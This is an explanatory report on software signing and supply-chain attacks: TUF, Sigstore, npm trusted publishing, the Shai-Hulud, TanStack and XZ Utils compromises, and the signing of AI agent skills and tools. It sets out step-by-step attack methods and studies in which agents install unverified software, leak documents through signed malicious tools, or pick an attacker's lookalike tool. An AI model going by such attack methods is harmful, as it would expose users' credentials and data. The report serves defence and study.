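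Ayer also found that many programs other than browsers copy Mozilla's list of authorities but lose the cut-off dates. Most of them would still accept new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. An agent's client may well be one of these programs, in which case the bookkeeper's browser could reject a server's certificate that the agent accepts, or the reverse.

Entrust stayed in the certificate business by vetting applicants for another authority, SSL.com. Mozilla supported the arrangement because SSL.com would check that applicants controlled their domains, issue the certificates and take responsibility for any incidents. Those certificates therefore count towards SSL.com's record, even though customers buy them through Entrust.

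## Package signing after an account is stolen: TUF, Sigstore and npm

After a key theft on Windows or the web, users depend on revocation, which often comes late or never reaches their computers. Package registries, which supply much of the code inside tool servers and plugins, have the same problem. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) proposed an update system that stays mostly safe while a thief holds some of its keys and lets the owners replace those keys.

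Two incidents from August 2008 show the problems TUF was designed to address. An attacker broke into a server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora sent its users a replacement key, but in a package signed with the old key, which the attacker might have had. Around the same time, an attacker got a signing system at Red Hat to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Red Hat believed that the key had never left the special hardware that stored it, but the company still had no secure way to make its customers' computers reject the signed packages.

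### The four roles in TUF

Samuel and colleagues developed The Update Framework (TUF) from Thandy, an updater for the Tor anonymity network. Mathewson (2009) designed Thandy to resist an attacker who runs some of the mirrors, the servers that hold copies of the software, and who may also break into the main repository.

Such an opponent can do harm using only genuine files, which ordinary signatures don't prevent. In a rollback attack, they serve an old version that has a valid signature but a known flaw. In a freeze attack, they keep sending an outdated list of releases, so the user doesn't learn about a security fix. They can also combine files from different dates, such as a new program and an old, flawed library.

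TUF uses separate keys to sign separate statements:

| Role | What its keys sign | Suggested lifetime of the signed file |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Up to several years |
| Targets | The hash and length of each package file | About the time between releases |
| Snapshot (called "release" in 2010) | The current version of every other signed list, except the timestamp file | Slightly longer than the time between releases |
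| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | A day or two |

The client starts with the timestamp file, which gives the hash of the snapshot file. The snapshot file gives the hash of the targets file, which gives the hash of the package. The client checks each hash and rejects any signed file that has expired or is older than the last copy it accepted. Because the snapshot covers the whole repository, these checks also protect the bookkeeper from an outdated version of a package that the firm has never installed.

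TUF combines content pinning with publisher signing. The client accepts only a file that matches an exact hash, as it would with a commit pin, but it gets the current hash from a list signed by the publisher, so a new version doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

### What a thief can do with each key

Suppose the invoice reader's repository has three root keys, any two of which must sign, and one key for each other role. Timestamp files expire after one day and snapshot files after a week. The developer releases version 1.5 on June 2 to fix a security flaw. A thief can intercept the bookkeeper's downloads, as Samuel and colleagues assume, and has also stolen one key.

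The thief can use the timestamp key each day to sign a new timestamp file that points to the snapshot of June 1, when version 1.4 was the newest. The bookkeeper's client then reports that everything is up to date. But the snapshot file expires on June 8 and the thief can't renew it, so the client reports a problem. The thief has delayed the fix by six days but hasn't installed anything.

A thief who steals one of the three root keys can't use it alone, because the client requires two root signatures. The holders of the other two keys can sign a new root file that drops the stolen key. If the thief gets two root keys, they can name their own keys for every role, and the owners have to reach users through some other trusted channel to recover.

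The benefit of the second signature is easy to calculate. If each root key has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%,

compared with 2% for a single key. This only works if the owners store the keys separately. Three keys on the same laptop are about as safe as one.

In Samuel and colleagues' analysis, a thief needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together to install malware. With only the targets key, the thief can sign a list in which "version 1.5" has the hash of a malicious file, but the client will reject the list because its hash doesn't match the one in the snapshot file.

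That protection is weaker on a busy registry, where developers publish at all hours and the servers would normally sign new snapshot and timestamp files automatically. A thief who has a developer's targets key and can upload files in the developer's name would then get all the signatures they need. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that automation can leave the targets role with "essentially full responsibility" for what users install, and they recommend requiring at least two signatures for that role too.

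TUF can at least confine the damage from a stolen key to one package. In a trial with PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own targets role, so a stolen developer's key could sign only that developer's library. *Diplomat* (2016) extended this kind of delegation and estimated from PyPI's traffic that over 99% of users would be safe even if an attacker controlled the registry unnoticed for a month. That estimate is for a break-in at the registry, but most of the recent attacks on npm started with a developer's account or build system.

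### Sigstore replaces the key with a login

A volunteer who publishes a small package may not want to guard a signing key for ten years. Sigstore, a signing system whose designers published it in 2022, removes the need to. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes its main parts as short-lived keys, an ordinary login and a public log. They fit together like this:

1. The developer's signing program generates a new pair of keys.
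2. The developer logs in to an existing account, and the account provider issues a signed token that names it.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account for a few minutes.
4. The program signs the package and deletes the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which works much like the logs of web certificates.

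The log entry records when the signing took place, so the signature stays valid after the certificate expires, as with an Authenticode timestamp.

Sigstore leaves no signing key on the developer's disk for a thief to copy, but a thief who takes over the developer's login can sign in the developer's name until the developer recovers the account. Someone must then find the malicious release and remove it from the registry. Users also need to know which account to expect, since anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own name.

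### Provenance and trusted publishing

The account that signs can belong to a program instead of a person. Many projects build their packages with an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub Actions, which can issue the workflow its own identity token. The workflow uses this token to sign a provenance attestation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, explains that the signing certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. npm introduced these attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, both using Sigstore, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

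Trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, determines who may upload a package. The developer tells npm once which repository and workflow file may publish the invoice reader. When that workflow runs, npm checks its identity token and gives it publishing permission that expires within minutes. The developer no longer has to keep a long-lived npm token, which works like a password, on a laptop or in the build system. Trusted publishing also automatically produces provenance, a record of where the package came from.

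An impostor who uploads a lookalike package can't produce a provenance attestation from the real project's repository, and neither can a thief who has only the developer's npm password. A user who requires that attestation should therefore be able to reject uploads from both.

### Stolen npm accounts and the Shai-Hulud worm

Trusted publishing arrived shortly before a run of attacks on npm:

| Date | Malicious packages | What the attacker used |
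|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18 packages maintained by Josh Junon | The maintainer's account |
| September 2025 | 195 packages, with over 500 malicious versions | Credentials collected by the Shai-Hulud worm |
| March 31, 2026 | Two versions of axios | The lead maintainer's npm account |
| May 11, 2026 | 84 files in 42 TanStack packages, then over 170 packages | The project's release workflow |
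| June 1, 2026 | At least 32 Red Hat packages | An employee's GitHub account |

The counts for 2025 come from SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. When a developer installed a package infected with Shai-Hulud, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, which then spread the worm to other developers. npm accepted these versions because each upload came from an account with permission to publish.

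GitHub, which owns npm, responded by making stolen tokens less useful. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set limits on token lifetimes from October and ended the older "classic" tokens in mid-November. GitHub also urged maintainers to switch to trusted publishing. *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), which GitHub published in July, announced that tokens that skip two-factor authentication would soon be unable to change a package's maintainers or trusted publishing settings. A thief with such a token could otherwise add their own workflow as a trusted publisher.

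These changes didn't end the thefts. An attacker published malicious versions of Axios, a library that many JavaScript programs use to make web requests, directly from the maintainer's account. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to replace certificates it used to sign its own programs. One stolen npm account had put an unrelated company's signatures in doubt. The worm was still around in October 2026, when an infected version of the tensorlake package appeared on npm, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

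### Malicious packages with valid provenance

The attacks of May and June 2026 were worse for provenance, because the attackers published through the projects' own workflows. TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, describes the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the code from their own copy of the repository. A workflow that checked the size of the package ran the proposed code with the main project's privileges.
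2. That code put altered files in a cache that the project's other workflows also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files. They read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The attestations on the malicious packages named the correct repository, workflow and branch (main), because the malicious code had run inside that workflow. A user who compared them with an earlier, honest attestation would have found nothing wrong. TUF's designers had treated the ability to get files signed as equivalent to stealing the key, and the TanStack attacker had that ability.

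Several reports said that the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated attestation. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from altering each other's caches or reaching the signing secrets, and would have blocked this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but the distinction is real. It's hard for the bookkeeper to use, though, because they would need to know how a stranger's build service handles its cache.

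The TanStack attack left evidence outside the attestation. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because the release workflow's tests failed, but the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. An independent party could also rebuild the package from its source on separate machines and compare the results, much like the countermeasure to Thompson's compiler. The rebuilt package would have lacked the malicious code, because the attacker never changed the source.

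In the Red Hat case, the attacker used the stolen GitHub account to add a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches of the company's repositories. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm checked the name of the workflow file but accepted it from any branch. The rules that protected the main branch therefore never applied. The attestations were valid and correctly recorded the short-lived branches, so a client that accepted releases only from the main branch would have refused the packages. According to Unit 42, the affected packages had about 80,000 downloads a week in total.

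In September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the security company CloudSEK had found another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

GitHub has since closed some of these routes. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes changes that include a read-only cache for workflows that outsiders can trigger, which would have stopped the second step of the TanStack attack. npm also offers staged publishing, in which a workflow uploads a release and a maintainer then approves it with a second factor. Since September 2026, the maintainer can approve a release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

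Staged publishing resembles TUF's rule that two keys must sign. If the workflow has permission only to stage releases, an attacker who controls it still needs the maintainer's approval to publish. The maintainer may approve a malicious release without looking closely, especially if they were expecting a real one.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, says that publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor authentication is the most secure method today for many projects, because an automatic workflow has more hidden parts that can go wrong. The TanStack attack supports this argument. But a release published by hand normally has no provenance, so users can't easily distinguish it from one published by a thief.

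### The trusted-publishing flaw of October 2026

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw it called SlugFest, which let an attacker publish without stealing anything. When a developer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name, such as "smithtools/invoice-reader". GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the workflow's identity token, but npm didn't check that number until the repository had published its first version through trusted publishing, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains.

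Suppose the invoice reader's developer sets up trusted publishing but keeps releasing by hand, and later renames the "smithtools" account. A stranger can register the old name, create a repository called "invoice-reader" and add a workflow file with the expected filename. npm would let that workflow publish the next version. The release would also get a valid attestation, and its repository name would match the one in npm's settings.

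Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. It demonstrated the attack on its own package and doesn't know whether anyone has used it on a real one. According to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, Bloom reported the flaw on June 6 and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after July 8.

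GitHub announced its fix on October 2. A new trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the workflow publishes successfully, and the first successful release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. This leaves an attacker little time to claim an abandoned name. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say in its statement whether settings that had published before the change also got this protection.

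### How many packages have attestations

Estimates of how many packages carry provenance differ widely. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) checked the latest version of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby), and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6% of them, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages.

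The two results are compatible. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, favoured frequent publishers in one sample, and counted a package if any of its releases had provenance. Registries also contain many packages that haven't been updated for years. An actively maintained package is therefore much more likely to have provenance, but still far from certain to have it.

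Other kinds of signature are more common. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires a signature on every file, and 99% of sampled packages had one. npm signs every release with its own key, but that signature only shows that npm distributed the file, so a release from a stolen account gets a valid signature too.

Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that publishers should sign packages even if registries can secure their own logins, because packages often reach users through mirrors, company proxies and other copies that the registry doesn't control. If the bookkeeper's firm installs the invoice reader from an internal copy, npm's login checks can't show whether someone altered that copy, but the publisher's signature can.

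### How few users check

Provenance can protect users only if something checks it before installation. Since November 2025, the installer pnpm has had an optional setting that rejects a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. With this setting on, if the invoice reader's developer has published with provenance before, a version without it fails to install. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that use the setting.

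Santos-Grueiro tested it on 1,000 of the most popular npm packages and found that 16 wouldn't install. A single security fix for semver, a library that compares version numbers, caused 14 of those failures. Its maintainers had published the fix by hand for users of an older version, so it looked just like a release from a stolen account. Among 997 recently updated packages, 7.6% wouldn't install.

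The benefits of pnpm's setting were more limited. Only 17.5% of the npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023 had any earlier evidence to compare with. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents involving stolen credentials. The setting would have flagged 17 of them, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of those.

A stricter client could require the same repository, workflow and branch every time, which would have caught the Red Hat releases. But this check flagged 75.8% of the packages with at least two such signatures, largely because many projects release each version from a new tag. A client can flag fewer packages by accepting any version tag, although an attacker with enough access to the repository can create one too.

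AI agents rarely check signatures before installing software. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked coding assistants to install copies of six research software projects. Some copies had valid signatures or attestations, some had signatures or attestations from the wrong signer, and some had neither. In 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened any of this evidence only nine times before installing, and they never ran a command to verify it. Adding an approval step before each command made no real difference. In a smaller test with more capable models, the most capable one verified nothing.

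The study covered software installed from a local copy rather than from npm, and Shan didn't ask the assistants to check anything. Still, people usually ask agents to install software in much the same way. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports figures from Bloom suggesting that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against such installations, but even a much lower number would be too many for a person to check by hand.

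Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the checking, since neither the model nor the approval step did. An installer can do it too. Since version 11, pnpm has by default waited one day before accepting a new release, although it makes an exception if no older release fits. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases without checking signatures, though all 41 came from attacks that were discovered.

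## Signed agent tools that misbehave, and names that change hands

Several proposals would extend signing from packages to the skills and tools that agents load, but a signature doesn't limit what the publisher's own code does with the bookkeeper's invoices.

### Seven checks before a skill loads

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, treats every skill as untrusted code until somebody has verified its behaviour. The signer signs the skill's contents together with a manifest, which gives the signer, a version number, a sensitivity label, the actions the skill may take and a verification level. At start-up, before reading any outside input, the program that runs the agent does the following:

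1. It reads the manifest and rejects unknown or missing fields.
2. It looks up the signer in the firm's own list of trusted signers.
3. It checks that the signature matches the manifest and contents.
4. It checks that the signer may sign skills with that sensitivity label.
5. It checks that the user is cleared for that label.
6. It checks that the signer has the authority to claim that verification level.
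7. It passes the list of permitted actions to a gate that will check each tool call.

If any step fails, the skill doesn't load. If a person later approves the agent's change to a skill, someone has to verify the new version before the next session.

The verification level determines how often the gate interrupts the user. With an unverified skill, the bookkeeper must approve every action that can't be undone, such as a payment. Metere expects busy people to approve such prompts without reading them, so the higher levels produce fewer prompts. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it keeps to its listed actions, which the gate then approves automatically. A "tested" skill has also passed adversarial tests, and the program stops the session if the skill's effects don't match the log of approved actions. The "formal" level requires a machine-checked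 proof, which Metere calls aspirational.

The scheme assumes that nobody has stolen the firm's signing key. Metere's company makes the software the scheme is based on, and the paper only sketches how to evaluate the scheme.

### A certificate tied to an agent's tools

A payroll service that receives a request from the bookkeeper's agent needs to know what that agent can do. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's complete list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's identifier, version, permissions and hash.

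When the agent requests access, the verifier checks that the certificate leads back to a trusted authority, then recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. It also checks the limits on the agent's access and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. If the agent has gained a web browser since certification, the hash no longer matches and the verifier refuses access. The verifier also refuses access after an honest update to the invoice reader, until a responsible person authorises the new set of tools.

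For open-source tools, the hash covers the source code. For closed-source tools, it covers only a public description, such as the name, version and input schema, so the code can change without changing the hash, as with a hash of an MCP tool definition.

Some products, including Microsoft's Agent Marketplace toolkit, already support signing. Metere's open-source framework enclawed has a loader for signed modules, and NVIDIA publishes a catalogue of signed skills.

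### A signed tool that leaked documents

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested what happens when the publisher is dishonest. They built document tools that worked as advertised but also contained hidden code. Each release had a valid signature, and the agent's software had pinned the publisher's key and used TUF-style metadata to find the current release.

In one test, an agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to an outside text-recognition service and posted a press summary. The firm's policy allowed the service to see financial documents but not the personnel or board documents. In all three trials, the tool's request to the service contained data from those documents as well as the invoice, and the agent still completed its tasks.

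MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which addresses a tool can contact, missed this leak in all seven of its configurations, although the stronger ones always blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address. It missed the leak because the text-recognition service was on the allowed list and MCPGuard isn't designed to control which documents a request contains. Metere's gate would probably approve the request too, because its network permission also specifies only the destination.

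Reviewing the tools beforehand was also unreliable. An automated code scan flagged only one of the 52 signed releases with hidden code after the researchers had obscured the code. Running each release for three calls in a test environment flagged 28, so a short trial period would have given the other 24 a clean track record.

### Disposable copies

Aun and colleagues propose a remedy called germline execution, which limits what data the tool receives instead of trying to recognise bad code. At installation, it starts the tool in a clean process that never handles user data. For each call, it groups the possible recipients by which documents they may see and makes a separate copy of the process for each group.

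Suppose the bookkeeper asks a tool to annotate an invoice, using a salary sheet for reference. The text-recognition service is allowed to see only the invoice, while the agent is allowed to see both documents. One copy of the tool gets only the invoice, and its request goes to the service through a broker, a program that handles all the tool's network requests. Another copy gets both documents and returns its result to the agent, but the broker never delivers that copy's requests to the service. The system discards both copies after the call. Any hidden code still runs, but the copy that can reach the service has no salary data to leak.

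Aun and colleagues compared this with weaker defences on 51 attack cases, running each three times:

| Defence | Attack runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Valid signature and pinned publisher key | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| Signature, plus sensitivity labels on the tool's output | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
| Signature and labels, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
| All of the above, plus a fresh process for each call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
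| One disposable copy per call, with all the documents | 9 of 153 (5.9%) |
| Disposable copies separated by recipient | 0 of 153 |

The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, so the percentages don't show how often real tools leak. They also had a model generate another 91 malicious variants. A list of allowed destinations stopped all 71 that contacted the attacker's own server but none of the 20 that used a permitted destination. The researchers detected no leaks from any of the 91 when they used separate copies.

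The detector looked for random strings planted in the documents, and it could have missed an unusual encoding. The better reason for confidence is a mathematical proof that a destination's requests can't depend on the contents of documents it isn't allowed to see. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The firm has correctly labelled its documents and decided who may see them.
- The operating system's core and the broker work correctly.
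- Each copy can communicate only through the broker.
- The clean process contains no user data.
- File names and the other details of a call are public.
- Any reply from a destination may contain anything that destination was allowed to see.

A small firm could easily break the assumption about file names without noticing. A copy that isn't allowed to read a document still receives its name, so a file called "Dismissal of J. Smith" would reveal something even if its contents stayed private. The proof also doesn't cover information leaked through the timing of requests. Running the copies one after another cut that leak from about 40 bits per second to at most 0.61.

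Remote tools get weaker protection because the firm can't copy a process running on someone else's machine. The system can only put the strictest label on their replies. In one test, that label blocked three public posts by an honest remote tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

The method also covers only the disclosure of data. An invoice reader could still return a thief's bank account number or send a harmful command to a permitted service. For the bookkeeper, a diverted payment might well cost more than a leaked invoice. The method adds only 10 to 49 milliseconds to a call that needs one copy, so the main burden is probably writing and maintaining the labels.

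### Keys, accounts and names

In these experiments, the publisher was at least the one the agent expected. But agents and users often choose a component by name, and a name can pass to a different publisher without anyone forging a signature.

| What the client recognises | Who can supply the next version | How this can change |
|---|---|---|
| A key | Anyone who can use the private key | Theft, or sale of the key with the business |
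| An account | Anyone who can log in or publish through it | Theft, transfer or account recovery |
| A name | Whoever the registry or model currently connects with it | Re-registration, a copycat, or a switch to another registry |

A client that checks only for a valid signature would accept a copycat's tool, because the copycat can sign with their own key. Pinning the invoice developer's key lets the client reject the copycat's signature, even on a tool with the same name. With Sigstore, the client has to recognise the developer's account instead of a key.

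### Tools from the wrong provider

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often models choose a tool from the wrong server. They connected each of five models to an honest server with a tool for fetching a dataset, and to an attacker's server. The attacker's tool had either the same name as the honest tool or an unrelated one. Its description was unrelated, copied, or rewritten to sound officially approved. Its inputs either suited the task or didn't.

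This gave twelve combinations, and the researchers ran each one 50 times per model. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's tool in four of them.

| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Same name and description, unsuitable inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
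| Same name and description, suitable inputs | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Different name, "approved" description, suitable inputs | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |

A matching name alone almost never misled the models, but a matching name, description and set of inputs usually did. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, and asked the user which tool to use in 94% of those trials. Asking is safer than choosing silently, but the bookkeeper then has to tell two nearly identical tools apart.

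Five of the ten prompts stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but the three models that failed every time chose the attacker's tool on those too. The two tools were nearly identical, so random guessing would have picked the attacker's about half the time. Something consistent, perhaps the order in which the tools were listed, must have influenced their choice.

The study used a single task, so the rates for other tools could be quite different. The client can avoid the problem without a better model. It already tracks which server supplied each tool, so it can store the user's approval with that server's verified identity and reject any substitute server. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend this, and suggest signed manifests and permanent tool identifiers as ways to do it.

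### The false Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, the Cursor editor's own marketplace carried a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under the genuine name. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that the copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The malicious copy sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to open a back door for remote login. Cursor says that errors in the code and missing administrator rights would have stopped the back door from working on most computers.

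Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to the model host Fireworks AI and that Fireworks had exposed. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker then used another stolen credential to place the false copies "directly on the cache" that served the marketplace. The attacker did not take over Anthropic's account or create a lookalike listing.

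Publisher signing would have worked well here. If Anthropic had signed the extension with its own key and the editor had required that key, the altered file would have failed the check. A marketplace signature would have been less dependable, since an attacker inside the marketplace's systems might have been able to get one. A hash from Anthropic would also have exposed the change, but one from the same cache might not have.

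### When a name has no owner

The same name can also belong to different publishers in different registries. Cursor and several other editors are built on the same code as Microsoft's VS Code but can get extensions from Open VSX, a separate registry. *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, by the security company Koi, reports that these editors recommended extensions whose names nobody had claimed on Open VSX. Koi registered some of the names to keep attackers from taking them. More than 500 users installed its PostgreSQL extension, even though it had no icon and was described as a placeholder.

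According to TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data*, Pluto Security found 150 extension names that unrelated accounts had claimed on Open VSX, so developers who moved to an editor that uses it could end up with those accounts' packages. None of the packages was actively malicious at the time, though many ran code whenever the editor started.

Skills have a similar weakness because a skill index often points to a repository address instead of storing the files. If the owner abandons the repository, a stranger may be able to claim the address and supply new instructions under the old listing. Academic researchers took over seven abandoned repositories this way, which affected 121 skills.

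AIR, the company behind the landing-page skill, reports a much larger result from an investigation it calls SkillJacking. It says 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. This was probably a demonstration, because AIR introduces it with "we showed" and lists it between two pieces of its own research. But AIR doesn't say in its summary who took over the repositories or whether the agents ran any changed instructions. The figures are not evidence of a criminal attack, though they don't rule one out.

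*AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes a campaign that AIR disclosed on November 26 and named TrojanPony. The attackers hid malware in fake copies of popular coding skills, stole developers' credentials and used them to infect other projects. The campaign affected 487 GitHub repositories.

Pinning a reviewed commit or the original developer's key would protect existing users from a new owner, but it wouldn't protect someone who installs a counterfeit for the first time.

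### Attribution and revocation

Microsoft responded to the Exploder control by arguing that users can identify whom to blame from a signature. This argument partly holds for agent tools. If a signed invoice reader leaks data, the developer can't easily claim that someone altered the file after release, and other firms can use the file's hash to check whether they have the same release.

Aun and colleagues' system can also collect evidence against a particular release. When two copies of a tool send different requests to the same service, the system reruns the release to find out whether a forbidden document caused the difference. If it did, the system saves a record that an outside investigator can verify in about a third of a second. But the system noticed such differences only 12 times in the 153 attack runs, partly because most calls need only one copy, which leaves nothing to compare.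 The record also proves only that the release can leak, not that it leaked anything at the bookkeeper's firm.

Attribution also depends on whether the key is tied to the signer's true identity. Fox Tempest's Windows signatures would probably have led an investigator to people whose identities the group had stolen.

Revocation can protect later users if the marketplace acts quickly. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Vercel and GitHub removed a group of malicious skills within 12 hours of a disclosure by the security company Zenity. The removals did not affect copies people had already installed, which they had to delete by hand. Uninstalling the fake Cursor extension might not have been enough either, because it left behind scripts that kept running.

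A client could do better by checking for revocation before each use, as Zhou's verifier does whenever an agent requests access. It would need to block the exact release as well as the key, since the same hidden code could be republished under a new signer. Even then, revocation would protect the bookkeeper only after somebody had discovered the problem, and it couldn't recover any documents the tool had already sent.

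## XZ Utils and postmark-mcp: maintainers who earned trust before abusing it

A publisher can also behave well until people depend on its software, and then attack them. Nobody has stolen a key or taken over an account, so there is no rightful owner to raise the alarm. The best-documented case is XZ Utils, a free library and set of programs for compressing files that many versions of Linux include.

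### A helpful contributor

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how a contributor using the name Jia Tan took over much of the work:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29, 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Two other accounts press Collin to hand over the project |
| December 30, 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly, without needing Collin's approval |
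| March 18, 2023 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.4.2 |
| February 24, 2024 | Jia Tan publishes 5.6.0, which contains a backdoor |
| March 9, 2024 | Jia Tan publishes 5.6.1, with an improved backdoor |
| March 29, 2024 | Andres Freund discloses the backdoor publicly |

The two accounts that pressed Collin complained that good changes were waiting for months and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that Jia Tan was already helping a lot and might get a bigger role. The complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the accounts were probably fake.

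*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined the project's history and found that only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. Most of the text Jia Tan contributed was documentation and translations, which build up a regular record without attracting much scrutiny. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and moved the project to GitHub, which made Jia Tan the owner of its account there. In March 2023 Jia Tan redirected bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software, so any warning would have gone to the attacker.

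The backdoor worked in four steps:

1. Jia Tan added two compressed files to the public source as test data. They contained most of the harmful code in disguised form.
2. Jia Tan built the release archive by hand and included a build script with an extra command that wasn't in the public source.
3. When a Linux distribution such as Debian or Fedora built its own package from the archive, the script unpacked the harmful code and added it to the library.
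4. On those systems, the OpenSSH remote login server loaded the library indirectly. The harmful code then replaced the function that the server uses to check login signatures.

An attacker with the right private key could then run any command on the machine without logging in. The test files were a good hiding place because the project had long included damaged and handmade ones, which had no readable source to check them against.

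### Half a second

Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins on some Debian machines used a lot of processor time. He timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds before the xz update and 0.807 seconds after it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The extra half second came from the backdoor searching the computer's memory for the function it was built to replace.

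An earlier clue had appeared at the start of March, when Red Hat's systems began reporting memory errors in the new library. Jia Tan published a supposed fix and then quietly changed the backdoor to stop the errors. To anyone watching, Jia Tan looked like a maintainer who responded quickly to bug reports.

Freund told Debian on March 28, 33 days after the first backdoored release. Waiting three days before updating would have kept out the malicious tj-actions and Trivy releases, but not the XZ backdoor. Most users escaped because stable versions of Linux take much longer than three days to adopt new software, and 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 had mainly reached test versions. Jia Tan and some apparently fake accounts had been urging Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the backdoored releases faster. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

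### A genuine signature on an altered archive

The backdoored releases would have passed a publisher signature check. Collin confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both archives, and Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list after the discovery that Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023. Persson couldn't tell whether the attacker had prepared for a long time or had stolen an honest developer's key, since the signature would be valid either way. Freund thought theft was less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

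Jia Tan's track record was good too, and most of it was real. The changes were useful, and the code reviews were competent. An auditor who examined all of this work in January 2024 would probably have approved of Jia Tan as a maintainer.

Content pinning protected anyone who stayed on an older version, such as 5.4.5, which Debian went back to. It protected anyone moving to 5.6.0 only if a review caught the backdoor first. A reviewer who read the public source would have seen the odd test files but not the command that activated them. Comparing the release archive with the public source would have revealed the extra script, but such archives normally contain extra build files, so a difference alone wasn't suspicious. Arch Linux responded on March 28 by building its package directly from the public source.

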